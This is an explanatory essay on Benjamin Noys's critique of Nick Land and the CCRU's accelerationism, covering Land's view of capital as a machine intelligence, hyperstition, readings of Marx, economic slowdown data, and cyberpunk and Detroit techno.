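# Benjamin Noys's critique of Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

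## Nick Land, the CCRU and the idea of capital as a machine intelligence

Accelerationism is the view that the way beyond present capitalism is to intensify its processes instead of resisting them. The English philosopher Nick Land gave the view its most extreme form in essays from the 1990s. He described capital as an inhuman intelligence, made up of markets and machines, that was outgrowing human control, and he wanted this process to go faster. The critical theorist Benjamin Noys, who thinks Land was wrong, named the view.

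Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, when he resigned and left academia. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his shorter writings, recall in their introduction that he drew adulation and loathing in about equal measure and outraged Marxists in particular. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), an experimental theory group, formed at Warwick in 1995. Sadie Plant set it up and Land led it after she left academia, according to *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, an essay on accelerationist uses of fiction. Spike Art Magazine places the critic Mark Fisher, the writer Kodwo Eshun and the musician Steve Goodman in its circle, and lists jungle music and esotericism among the unit's interests. Urbanomic, Land's publisher, dates the unit's ejection from the philosophy department to 1997. Land later became a theorist of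 neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement.

Noys is Professor of Critical Theory at the University of Chichester and writes from the left. He first came across Land's work while writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille, the subject of Land's only book from his Warwick years.

### "Accelerate the process"

Land took his main concepts from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Deterritorialization is their word for the loosening of people, goods and desires from fixed places, roles and codes. Reterritorialization is the reverse, when family, state or property ties them down again. For example, a young woman's parents expect her to work the family farm and marry a neighbour's son. She leaves for a new factory in the city that pays wages to anyone who turns up. This is deterritorialization, because her labour, her money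 and her choice of husband are no longer tied to the village. Ten years later she has been reterritorialized by a mortgage, a household that lives on her wage, and a passport that lets her work in one country but not in the next.

Noys (2014) explains in *Malign Velocities* that, for Deleuze and Guattari, capitalism differs from earlier societies because it releases what those societies tried to hold in place. But the release is always provisional, because capitalism pulls desire back into the family. Deleuze and Guattari then ask which way a revolutionary should go. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, which they liken to a fascist economic policy. They ask whether revolutionaries might instead go further with the market, on the grounds that the flows of money and desire are not yet loose enough. Borrowing a phrase from Nietzsche, they speak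 of the need to "accelerate the process", and add that "we haven't seen anything yet".

Deleuze and Guattari put most of this as a string of questions, and Noys grants that it is one extreme moment in a book that offers other paths. He also takes their aim to be the meltdown of capitalism, because if capitalism survives by tying down again whatever it loosens, then enough loosening ought to break it. By 1980, in *A Thousand Plateaus*, Deleuze and Guattari had become more careful and warned repeatedly that loosening too fast could end in collapse or death. Land regarded this as a retreat and complained in a 1993 essay that the warnings threatened to "cripple and domesticate" everything the two had achieved. Many of Deleuze's readers came to hold that each deterritorialization brings a compensating reterritorialization. According to Mackay and Brassier, Land departed from this view by denying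 that the process had to stop at the point that keeps the system in balance.

Land's earliest essay in the collection, from the winter of 1988–89, had a recognisably left-wing purpose. He argued that trade tends to mix peoples and dissolve patriarchal kinship, and that capitalism holds this tendency back by preserving the family and the nation-state. He thought revolution would free the tendency, and he expected that revolution to come from a militant feminism. The essays of 1992 to 1994 make much the same argument, but in them the family and the state hold back a machine.

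### The argument of the 1990s essays

Land makes the case in "Circuitries" (1992), "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick in May 1994. All three predate the CCRU, which printed "Meltdown" in 1997. The prose is dense and half fictional, so readers have to extract the steps of the argument.

In *Fanged Noumena*, Land builds on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its basic concept is the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it cuts the heating in a room that has become too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Wiener's followers tended to see positive feedback as a fault that would wreck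 the system if left unchecked. In "Circuitries", Land replies that they had confused two kinds of runaway process. The short-range kind burns itself out, like the howl, while the long-range kind, in which he includes capital, changes its own design as it grows.

Land gives no worked example, but his remarks on automated finance suggest one. Suppose two trading firms start with the same amount of computing equipment, and each earns 20 per cent a year on it. The first reinvests nine tenths of its profit in equipment, while the second reinvests half and lets its partners spend the rest. After twenty years the first firm has about 27 times the equipment it began with and the second about 7 times, so the first owns about four fifths of the total. When returns are equal, equipment concentrates in the firm that reinvests more, whether or not anyone intends it.

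So far this is only growth, and Land thinks it is a mistake to reduce positive feedback to growth. The firms' orders also help pay for the next generation of chips. Better chips make it profitable to automate some decision that a human trader used to make, such as how to price a bond, and once one firm has done it the others must follow or lose the business. This changes both the rate of return and the kind of thing that earns it. In "Machinic Desire" Land calls the financier who strives to double ten billion dollars a "servo-mechanism", a part that moves when a signal tells it to. He treats greed as a sign that a person is coupled to a positive feedback loop, rather than as a private vice. Land expected even these people to disappear into automatic finance, with human ownership surviving in name only.

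A loop of this kind rewards anything that makes it better at finding profit, and thinking does that. This is why Land writes near the start of "Meltdown" that "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". Industry had already taken manual work from the craftsman and given it to machines, and in "Circuitries" Land expects the same to happen to thought: "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering". Thinking began in brains, but they are too limited for its further development. He allows that artificial intelligence might take a few decades to overtake the biological kind. He expects people to be slow to notice, because the functions of the cerebral cortex are among the last that machines take over, and until then technology still looks like a tool under human control.

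This has aged well for something written in 1992. In "Meltdown" Land also backed connectionism, the branch of AI that uses networks of simple units that learn, over expert systems, which follow rules written in advance. Today's leading models descend from connectionism. But many people could agree that markets would pay for thinking machines and still deny that the market is itself such a machine. Land believes it is one because he thinks markets are already the intelligence of the productive system. He writes that removing an economy's markets to rescue it from capital would make as much sense as removing a worker's cortex to cure false beliefs.

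Land takes the origin of life as his precedent for a new system that grows inside an old one and then discards it. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, carbon molecules began as components of the crystals' machinery, took over more and more of the copying, and eventually no longer needed the crystals. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a parallel with a change now under way in how information passes between generations. Land follows him, comparing human society to the clay. The clay hypothesis is itself speculative, and at most it makes such a takeover conceivable.

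Human beings figure in Land's account mainly as resistance. "Meltdown" calls man "a problem, drag". Land calls the organised resistance the Human Security System, and he includes families and the individual self in it as well as governments. The self belongs there because he reads Freud as describing each organism as a small fortified city that screens out its surroundings. He treats both fascism and social democracy as allergic reactions to an economy that had slipped out of its owners' control in the late nineteenth century, and he dismisses socialism as nostalgia. For Land, revolution must therefore move away from regulation and leave the processes already "tearing down the social field" to an increasingly unrestrained market.

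At this point in "Machinic Desire", Land inserts phrases from the *Anti-Oedipus* passage without their question marks. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether going further with the market might be the revolutionary path, and Land turns their question into an instruction. He also drops their hope of an exit. His revolution need not produce a new society, and he writes that "the forces of production are going for the revolution on their own".

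In "Meltdown", Land gives a reason for still urging people to act. He argues that nobody has to build the future, and that the work is to dismantle the past by clearing away whatever slows the loop down. He was still thinking along these lines in 2017, when he wrote *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* in much plainer prose. There he argues that decisions take time, that events now outrun them, and that the basic phenomenon looks like "a brake failure".

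The last step concerns time. "Machinic Desire" describes what people see as the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to assemble itself out of its enemy's resources. *Thinking at the Edge of Collapse* (the Italian article's own English title; the original is *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*) attributes two theses to Land: that the future is as real as the past, and that it can interfere with the present. A more sober reading, which claims less than Land did, is that if every route through modern history leads to machine intelligence, the end point might explain the route better than any particular invention or war does. Similarly, someone who knows where the bottom of a valley is can predict more about where rainwater will go than someone who has studied a single gully. The steps about feedback and automation do not depend on either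 thesis, so a reader can accept them and reject both theses.

"Meltdown" even gives a timetable, with thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the length of the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the series continued forever, the gaps would add up to 512 years, so infinitely many thresholds would fall before 2012. This shows what Land means when he says that history is converging. As a forecast it has little support, since he offers no measurements from which the dates would follow, and 2012 passed without the convergence he predicted.

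### Hyperstition, and why the theory reads like fiction

If culture is part of the loop, a false description of the future may help bring that future about. The CCRU called such a fiction a hyperstition, a word that Avanessian and Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, break down into "hype" and "superstition". When Carstens (2009), in *Hyperstition*, asked for a definition that normal academics could understand, Land answered that it was "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". His example was cyberspace, which began as fiction and attracted investors, whose money turned it into working technology. In an older example, he said that believers who treat Jerusalem as a city with a special destiny in world history have put so much into it that it now has one.

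In this modest sense hyperstition is hard to dispute. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and economists have long studied such cases. The CCRU's definition went much further. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* reproduces the four characteristics that the unit listed on its website. The first is the modest one, an element of culture "that makes itself real". The others are that a hyperstition works as a time-travelling device, intensifies coincidences, and is a "Call to the Old Ones", a name that evokes the ancient beings of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Land told Carstens that, from the side of the Old Ones, human minds are only incubators through which something outside historical time gets in. The cyberspace example doesn't support any of these further claims, since a novel and some investors could produce that result within a few years.

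This idea explains why the CCRU wrote as it did. Writers on capital normally stand back from it and judge it, but Land held that there is no point outside capital from which to oppose it, a position called immanence. Mackay and Brassier describe how he gave up criticising technology from a distance and tried to make theory a working part of the process it described. So "Machinic Desire" opens with a scene from the film *Blade Runner*, and "Meltdown" reads in places like a cyberpunk novel without a plot. The CCRU later published an interview with an invented professor. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that at a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry while jungle music played.

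This makes the argument harder to assess. A hyperstition only has to spread, so being false does not count against it. A reader of "Meltdown" often cannot tell which sentences Land would defend as true and which he included for effect. The steps above can be read as an argument only because "Circuitries" and "Machinic Desire" contain so much ordinary reasoning.

### How the view got its name

Noys came across this work in the early 1990s, when he was also reading about the New Right and its aim of dissolving the state. Struck by the resemblance, he coined the phrase "Deleuzian Thatcherism" for what Land was doing. The joke's serious point is that Land had taken a vocabulary its inventors meant for revolution against capitalism and ended up demanding freer markets, which the British government of the 1980s had also wanted, for other reasons.

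Interest in Land revived in the 2000s, and Noys returned to the subject looking for a more exact term. He chose "accelerationism", which he used in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), a critique of contemporary continental theory. Land was not the book's main subject. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains that the book treats accelerationism as one variety of "affirmationism", Noys's word for recent European philosophers' habit of prizing affirmation over negation. The word "accelerationism" had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, in which the Accelerationists want to share advanced technology with the common people. Noys had read the novel and forgotten the word, and he attributes the borrowing to his unconscious.

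He meant the term as a criticism. Others soon adopted it with approval, including a group on the left that wanted to use capitalist technology for socialist ends, and its meaning has changed with its users. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), Noys defines it as a movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". This describes the left-wing version well but fits Land much less well, because his essays of the 1990s offer people no such future. He wrote in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

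## Noys on whether capital can run itself

Noys's basic objection to Land is that capital only appears to run itself, and that Land mistook the appearance for reality. He argues this in *Malign Velocities*, mainly in the introduction and the fourth chapter, which deals with cyberpunk and the CCRU. The introduction is about Land's French predecessors, but its objections apply to Land at least as well, because he adopted their position and dropped most of its qualifications.

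### Where the growth comes from

Marx used the term "fetishism of capital" for the error of treating capital as something that grows by its own power, when its growth depends on labour and on relations between people. The error is easy to make with a savings account, where £100 can become £105 in a year, apparently by itself. If the bank has lent the money to a bakery, the extra £5 depends on the staff making bread that sells for more than the flour and their wages cost. It also depends on the owner paying the bank out of the difference, which a court would make her do if she refused.

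In his introduction, Noys writes that accelerationists accept as fact "capitalism's fundamental fantasy of self-engendering production". Land's feedback argument is open to this charge because it explains why the trading firm that reinvests more ends up with most of the equipment, but not where the profit comes from. The profit comes from savers, borrowers and other firms, whose money comes from somebody's work.

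Noys treats the error as more than simple stupidity, and admits that the same fantasy appears in Marx. In the fourth chapter he calls the dynamism that Land believed in a kind of material "transcendental illusion". Kant used the phrase for an illusion that persists after a person has seen through it, as the moon still looks bigger near the horizon to an astronomer. Similarly, a baker may know that prices only express relations between people and still go out of business if flour doubles in price. So Noys can agree with Land that capital compels people to act, but he holds that the compulsion comes only from people.

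He finds a hint of this in one of Land's favourite novels. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) compares its lawless Night City to an experiment by a bored researcher who keeps "one thumb permanently on the fast-forward button". Noys points out that this puts a planner behind a market that seems to run itself. A simile in a novel is very weak evidence about real markets. China, Land's best case of capital let loose, is better evidence, because its government decided where to let capital loose and how far. Land wrote in the 1990s that "neo-China arrives from the future", and he later moved there to work as a journalist. Noys replies that the Chinese state directed this development and was certainly not abolishing itself in the process.

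In his 2017 essay, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land credits Noys with naming the view but does not answer him on this point, though the essay contains material for an answer. Land describes a circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other", and adds, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." An influenza virus relies on its host's cells for energy and copying, but biologists do not explain its spread by the cells' goals. Similarly, capital could depend on human labour at every step and still follow a course that no person chose.

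I think this is a good reply to the bare charge of fetishism, because it shows that capital could depend on labour and still be independent of human purposes, though not that it is. Unlike infected cells, people can find out what is happening to them and agree to change the rules.

### Telling an attack on capital from capital's own strategy

Noys presents the French theory of the 1970s as a contest in which writers tried to outdo one another, each accusing the others of holding on to a way out of capitalism. Deleuze and Guattari hoped that desire would break capitalism once it was loose enough. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard answered in *Libidinal Economy* (1974) that they still imagined an innocent desire that capitalism fed on, when the only desire available was capitalism's own. Two years later the sociologist Jean Baudrillard objected that Lyotard, too, had kept desire as an opposing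 force, and that only death could reverse the system. Noys thinks winning this contest is self-defeating, because a writer who has given up every position outside capital can no longer tell a strategy against capital from capital's own strategy.

This is the argument behind Noys's label "Deleuzian Thatcherism". In 1979 the Thatcher government abolished exchange controls, which had limited how much money people could move out of Britain. A banker who wanted higher returns and a philosopher who wanted flows of money to dissolve the social order would both have supported the measure, differing only in what they expected it to do.

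In the 1990s Land set markets against capitalism. Noys traces this opposition to the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought of capitalism as a monopolistic "anti-market" that had grown up on top of ordinary trade. Braudel saw markets as local, face to face and within people's control, and capitalism as speculative and opaque. Noys observes in his fourth chapter that Land kept the opposition but gave the market all the features Braudel had used to identify capitalism. Land was left demanding capitalism without the state.

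Noys also doubts that acceleration would lead beyond capitalism. Marx wrote that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and accelerationists took this as a reason to try to break through that barrier. Noys replies that capitalism survives by breaking through its own barriers. When a firm has sold a phone to everyone who wants one, it brings out a new model, lends people the money to buy it, or opens shops in another country. Each move overcomes one limit and sets up the next, so on this view acceleration never reaches a final limit. David Cunningham, who largely sides with Noys in his review essay *A Marxist heresy?*, treats this as the book's central argument.

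By 2017 Land had come to treat destroying capitalism and intensifying it as the same thing, writing that "the auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is". This position is consistent, and Noys can no longer accuse him of confusing two strategies, because Land says there is only one. But "revolution" now means whatever capital does next, so someone who turned to Land in 1993 for a way past capitalism would no longer have a reason to follow him.

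Mark Fisher, a critic from the CCRU's circle, offered a way to keep some of Land's ambition without accepting that consequence. He had invited Noys to speak at an event on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in 2010, and he opens his Urbanomic essay *Terminator vs Avatar* by crediting Noys with bringing Lyotard's neglected book back into discussion. Fisher complained that Land had left out reterritorialization, by which he meant that new technology arrives together with old hardships, such as iPhones alongside food banks. *Post-Apocalypse Now*, a post on Fisher's blog k-punk, describes Land's 1990s texts as French theory "remixed to remove all traces of anti-capitalism".

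If Fisher is right, capitalism holds some things back, and one can ask whether a policy helps to free them. Abolishing exchange controls frees money, whereas shortening the working week as machines do more of the work would free time, a change employers have usually resisted. So the two strategies differ after all, and Noys's objection counts against Land but not against every accelerationist.

Land rejects the distinction as "wholly artificial". He argues that anything able to sustain acceleration will, by its essence, be capital, which makes the claim true by definition. If a public laboratory or a group of unpaid programmers sped up technology for decades, Land would have to count them as capital too, and the word would no longer refer to what Marx and Noys are arguing about. He also protects the theory by treating whatever slows capitalism down as outside interference. After the 2008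 crash, Noys noticed that this matched the politics of austerity, in which the problem was always that the state had spent too much and the market had never had a proper chance.

### What Marx wanted from capitalism

Land claims Marx as a forerunner, and a speech Marx gave in 1848 supports him well. In it, Marx voted for free trade because he said it breaks up old nationalities, pushes the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme, and so "hastens the social revolution". Noys adds similar evidence against his own side. In 1853 Marx seemed to welcome British rule's destruction of old India, and in 1859 he wrote that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

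Noys objects that accelerationists keep Marx's praise of destruction and leave out his account of struggle. Marx supported workers who fought for a shorter day, and he never suggested that factories should get worse so that the people in them would revolt. In his articles on India, he held that Indians would benefit from the railways only after a social revolution, and the *Communist Manifesto* allows that class conflict may end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". Noys accepts that history moves forward by its bad side, but he takes this to show where people have to fight, not as a reason to cheer for the bad side.

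Noys is clearly the better reader of Marx. Even in the speech that Land quotes, Marx backs free trade in its "revolutionary sense alone", and he meant a revolution that workers would make. Without the workers, he would have had no reason to vote for free trade. The shorter working day is also a problem for Land. Marx argued in *Capital* that when the law stopped British mill owners from lengthening the day, they bought better machines to get more out of each hour. In that case, the resistance that Land calls drag made the technology advance faster. Land could still be right about capital, even if he is a bad Marxist.

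Noys's earlier version of the charge was cruder. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* quotes him defining accelerationism as an exotic variety of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse, with the slogan "the worse the better". Maya Kronic, who co-edited *Fanged Noumena* under the name Robin Mackay, rejected this reading in a 2014 interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*. Kronic said that no author in the accelerationist canon wanted to speed up capitalism's contradictions, and that Deleuze and Guattari had said nothing ever died of contradictions. Velcro City's *Them's the brakes* supports this, reading the remark as an attack on Marxists who expected people to revolt once conditions became bad enough.

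Kronic is right that Land never hoped misery would drive people to revolt, since Land expected nothing from people. But Kronic's denial is too broad for the accelerationist movement as a whole. Armen Avanessian, who co-edited the anthology *#Accelerate* with Kronic, has said that all accelerationist thought rests on countering capitalism's contradictions by aggravating them.

Correcting the slogan also shows what Noys found missing. Kronic reads Land as saying that human politics is irrelevant to so large a process, and reasonably suggests that nobody should dismiss this view merely because it disappoints "our need to feel like agents of history". But Kronic also remarks that theorising about something seems to imply that something can be done about it. Land urged people to clear obstacles out of capital's way, which only makes sense if people can change its speed or direction. Cunningham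 makes a related complaint about the left-wing accelerationists of the 2010s, who want to put capitalist technology to new uses but cannot say who would do it.

Fisher thought Land's Marxist critics had less right to complain than they supposed. *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013), a post on the blog This Cage Is Worms, reproduces a passage in which Fisher mocks academics who write papers about antagonism and then go to the pub. Land had tried to live by his theory, and badly damaged his sanity in doing so. Fisher may well be right about the academics, but his criticism has no bearing on whether Marx thought the working day mattered.

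### The slowdown

Noys's remaining argument is about economic history. In his introduction he describes two opposing trends since the 1970s. Returns on investment in production fell, so capital moved heavily into debt and finance. Computers then made finance much faster, which made the whole economy look fast. He thinks accelerationism reflects only the second trend. *Anti-Oedipus* came out in 1972, just as the long post-war boom was ending, and Land's programme ran into the collapse of the dot-com bubble in March 2000.

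In his fifth chapter, Noys draws on the historian Gopal Balakrishnan, who called the culture of the period an "organized semblance" of dynamism that hid a slowdown in the real economy. Balakrishnan's list of its great innovations includes mobile phones, Walmart and subprime mortgages.

The idea that returns must fall goes back to Marx, who measured the rate of profit as surplus divided by everything the owner spends. Suppose a firm spends £100 on machines and materials and £100 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of £100. The rate is 100/200, or 50 per cent. If the firm later spends £300 on machines and materials while wages and surplus stay the same, the rate drops to 100/400, or 25 per cent. But machines also get cheaper. If the same machines and materials then cost only £150, the rate rises to 100/250, or 40 per cent. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether the rate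 will rise or fall, and economists have argued about it ever since. Noys mentions this debate but declines to enter it, which is awkward because his account of the slowdown relies on one side of it.

Productivity is easier to check. In official American figures, output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and then by about half that until the mid-1990s. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8 per cent growth and in 50 years at 1.4 per cent. The slowdown supports Noys, but growth then returned to around 3 per cent for roughly a decade, with computing behind much of the revival, before falling back to about half that rate in the 2010s.

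The revival is a difficulty for Noys because it began while Land was writing. Some of what Land saw in the 1990s was real, and it reached well beyond finance, but he wrongly expected it to reinforce itself and continue. Even ten strong years turned out not to be a new trend, so one strong year during the present boom in AI investment is weak evidence of one.

The evidence on profits supports Noys less well. In the American national accounts, profits have made up a larger share of income since the mid-2000s than they did in the 1980s. The return on capital could still have fallen if the stock of capital grew faster than output, but estimates of that return depend heavily on how economists value old buildings and machines. Noys's thesis also fits rich countries much better than the world as a whole. China built factories rapidly from the 1980s onwards, so some of the production missing from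 rich countries had moved there. Noys notes that work had shifted geographically, but he does not ask how this affects the claim that capitalism was slowing down.

Cunningham's version of the argument depends less on statistics. He distinguishes speed from historical acceleration, and suggests that capitalism can still provide speed but no longer historical acceleration. The replacement of feudal villages by factories and railways created a different kind of society, while the replacement of department stores by online shops only exchanges one form of capitalism for another. Life can therefore feel faster every year without a new kind of society emerging. But this argument relies on a judgement about what counts as new, and Land would say that a machine able to think is newer than anything the railways brought.

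The slowdown is therefore a limited objection to Land. His main prediction was that markets would pay for artificial intelligence, and they can do that in a sluggish economy. Investors who find poor returns in steel or retail have more reason to put their money into computing. If Noys is right about the slowdown, Land was wrong to picture capitalism as a single process speeding up everywhere, but he could still be right about artificial intelligence, the part he cared about most.

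### What evidence would decide the question

Marx and Land agree that no individual capitalist is in charge. An owner who pays double the going wage out of kindness will probably lose the business to someone who pays less. They disagree over whether capital is independent of everybody taken together. A language is a useful comparison, because no single speaker of English can change its grammar, yet the grammar does not exist apart from its speakers and changes when enough of them talk differently.

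There is historical evidence on both sides. François Mitterrand's government came to power in France in 1981 with a plan to nationalise banks and spend its way to growth. Money left the country, the franc came under pressure, and by 1983 the government had turned to austerity. Nobody had to organise this, and it looks very much like a system defending itself. By contrast, in early 1942 the American government ordered car makers to stop producing cars for civilians, and within months their plants were making tanks and aircraft. The owners still made a profit, but the state had decided what their plants would produce.

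Cases like these show that capital is hard to steer, and that the difficulty depends on how much force and agreement people can muster. To show that capital is an agent, Land would also need to show that capital itself finds another route to the same end when it meets an obstacle. Capital often seems to do this, as when a new tax leads to a new way of avoiding it, but accountants usually find that route because their clients pay them to look for it. The evidence would favour Land if accumulation kept getting around obstacles after owners, workers and governments had all tried in earnest to stop it. It would favour Noys if accumulation stopped when people withdrew their labour, or when courts no longer enforced the debts and property claims it depends on.

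The 2008 financial crisis is the closest thing so far to a test of whether capital can run itself. Much of the financial system seized up, and governments restarted it with public money. Noys could argue that a system in need of rescue was not running itself, while Land could reply that governments had no real choice and so acted as capital's hosts. To decide between these readings, someone would have to find a government that could have let the system fail, knew it could, and had a workable alternative ready.

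## Noys on anti-humanism, labour and merging with machines

Noys argues that capital cannot run itself, but he also has to explain why some readers were thrilled by Land's claims that it could and that nothing human would survive. He admits in the preface to *Malign Velocities* that he can't deny the appeal, particularly as an aesthetic. Anti-humanism rejects the human subject as the source of meaning, the agent of history or the measure of value, and Noys treats Land's version as a symptom of what it is like to work under capitalism.

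### Lyotard's factory workers

The argument begins with a passage in Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* about the English poor who went into the mines and factories of the industrial revolution. Lyotard invited his readers to spit on him, and wrote that these people "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body". He granted that they had not chosen it, but claimed that they enjoyed the exhaustion, the break-up of their families and villages, and the anonymity of the new suburbs. He was rejecting the view, held by much of the left, that factory work alienated people from their bodies and communities. According to Noys, Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left because of the remark. Lyotard later called *Libidinal Economy* his "evil book".

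He meant jouissance, a French psychoanalytic term for enjoyment so intense that it cannot be distinguished from pain. For example, a junior banker who works a hundred hours a week may complain and boast about it in the same sentence. An essay in TripleAmpersand (2020) places Lyotard between Bataille and Land, as the writer who gave anti-humanism a violent, material form that Land then took to its limits.

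The passage is poor history. It contains no testimony from any worker, and English factory workers campaigned for decades for a shorter day. Noys thinks it exaggerates something real, though he does not defend it as history. He thinks people who can escape neither work nor the threat of unemployment may try to want what they are going to get anyway. Accelerationism offers them a way to do this, and he thinks it makes a political defeat feel like a victory.

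Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing the labour it uses while still depending on labour as the source of wealth. Suppose a warehouse with 100 packers installs conveyors that let 60 ship the same number of parcels. The owner saves 40 wages, and rival warehouses have to do the same. The 40 who lose their jobs still need a wage, and the 60 who remain have to keep up with the conveyors. If Marx is right that profit comes from labour, the owners have also shrunk the source of their own profits. Noys concludes that technology has not brought the relief from work that people expected, and has left fewer workers doing more.

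He gives no figures for this, and the record is mixed. Average hours per worker in Britain have fallen since the early 1970s, but many more people in Britain and the United States had jobs when Noys was writing than did then. Most displaced workers eventually found other jobs, though often at lower pay. So capital had not expelled labour in general. Noys's narrower claim in his conclusion holds up better. He argues that capitalism will drop any particular kind of work very quickly, while making people's income and standing depend on having work.

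### The worker as part of the machine

Workers in this position might imagine escaping it by becoming part of the machine, because they could then no longer fall behind it. Noys considers this the fantasy underlying accelerationism and devotes a chapter to it, "Machine-Being". The chapter opens with a 1998 techno track in which a sampled voice wishes to be a machine, with arms and legs but no pain and no thought.

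Noys finds the earliest form of accelerationism in the Italian Futurists, who praised the beauty of speed in their 1909 founding manifesto and wanted to fuse the human body with machines of war. After the Russian Revolution, some communists hoped that a similar fusion would free workers. The Soviet poet Aleksei Gastev, who worked on the scientific organisation of labour in the 1920s, wanted workers to merge with their machines in order to direct them. Stalin's government closed the Central Institute of Labour in 1938 and shot Gastev the following year. Noys argues that failures of this kind led later accelerationists to accept capitalism's terms. Land kept the idea of merging with machines but dropped the aim of workers controlling them. In "Meltdown", industrial machines "dismantle the actuality of the proletariat" and turn workers into cyborgs. In a 1995 essay, the labour market "blurs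 into meatgrinder". Noys observes that the machine in these texts frees people from their bodies by destroying them.

To show what the fantasy leaves out, Noys turns to a psychiatric case that the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk published in 1919. Natalija A., a 31-year-old former philosophy student, believed that a former fiancé was controlling her through an electrical machine shaped like her own body, with a trunk like a coffin lid and batteries inside. Tausk thought that her body had first come to feel strange to her, and that she had then invented an outside cause. Deleuze and Guattari objected that Tausk had reduced a real, productive machine to a symbol, and they welcomed the breaking up of the self that he wanted to cure. Noys replies that they missed the anxiety of Natalija, the only person in the dispute who felt joined to a machine, which she experienced as persecution.

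Noys uses the case mainly to illustrate Marx's claim that capitalism makes the worker a "mere appendage" of the machine; a single delusion is not evidence about factories. He finds another illustration in Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), which the CCRU read as a manifesto. In the novel, a German officer seals his young lover, Gottfried, into a V-2 rocket and fires it. The philosopher Theodor Adorno had described such weapons as having no subject, but Pynchon's rocket has one in Gottfried, although he cannot steer it.

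Noys's simplest objection is that most work is boring. A clerk who copies figures from one spreadsheet to another may get a faster computer and still be bored. Noys says people in such jobs fill the time with talk and daydreams about sex, and accelerationists promise to bring the excitement of the daydream into the job, so that work "would (finally) be sexy". He thinks this promise hides both the boredom and what he calls friction, the ways bodies and people fail to fit the machine, from tiredness to strikes and sabotage.

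Noys adds that accelerationists often express contempt for real workers because the workers fail to enjoy their situation. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he cites nobody who expresses such contempt. In his passage, Lyotard credits workers with more enjoyment than they would have claimed, and Land in the 1990s scorned human beings in general.

### Cyberpunk and the Detroit assembly line

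Noys calls the culture that Land came out of "cyberpunk phuturism", taking the spelling from Phuture, a Chicago acid house group. Its founding text is Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The critic Joshua Clover found in the novel the "thrill and threat of dematerialization", as wealth and minds detach from bodies and most people become unnecessary. Noys adds that the novel's characters are just as excited by better bodies, such as one with retractable razor blades, and just as afraid of bad surgery and of falling behind. The hero, Case, is a hacker who cheated his employers. They punished him by damaging his nervous system so that he could no longer enter cyberspace, which left him stuck in his body, or what he calls the "meat". He is also a skilled man who has lost his trade, and Gibson conveys both the glamour of this world and the harm it does.

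Detroit techno is the second source, and Noys's best example. In the 1980s Juan Atkins, Derrick May and Kevin Saunderson, three young Black musicians who had met at school in the suburb of Belleville, made a faster, more mechanical dance music, mostly without vocals. Motown had been the sound of Detroit when its car factories were full of people, whereas techno imitated the robots that had replaced many of them at Ford.

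Noys sets this beside what radical Black car workers had said in the 1970s. The companies spoke of automation. The workers had a bitter name for it that combined the word with a racial slur, and they said that much of it was old-fashioned speed-up under unsafe conditions. Suppose a line turns out 50 cars an hour, so that each worker has 72 seconds to do a task. If the company raises the speed to 60 cars an hour with the same workers and tools, each worker has 60 seconds. Output per worker rises by a fifth, as it would if robots had taken over one job in six. An outsider who looked only at the output figures could therefore mistake the speed-up for technical progress.

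This supports Noys's warning about images of acceleration better than anything else in the book. It does not show that automation was a myth, since robots later took over much of the welding and painting in car plants.

The duo Drexciya carried the history further back, to the slave trade. On their 1997 album *The Quest*, they explained that Drexciya was an underwater country whose people were the children of pregnant African women thrown overboard by slavers, and had learned to live in the sea. For Noys, this connects very modern music with people whom capitalism used and then discarded, first on the ships and later in Detroit. He suggests that techno could be heard as a protest against smooth acceleration, but he offers this as one possible reading because the music also sounds like an escape from work into the future.

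The CCRU combined the novel and the music, added jungle and rave drugs, and lost most of this ambivalence. Land wrote of a state in which "impending human extinction becomes accessible as a dance floor". Noys points out that somebody has to be on the dance floor to enjoy this and to write about it afterwards. He also finds it telling that a cult of personality grew up around Land, who called for the end of the self.

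### Noys's alternative

Noys does not recommend simply slowing down. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi proposed a politics of withdrawal and "frugal expectations", and Noys answers that many people's expectations are already frugal. He prefers the critic Timothy Brennan's idea, drawn from Cuba, that socialism could offer the pleasures of a slower pace, though he finds it somewhat nostalgic.

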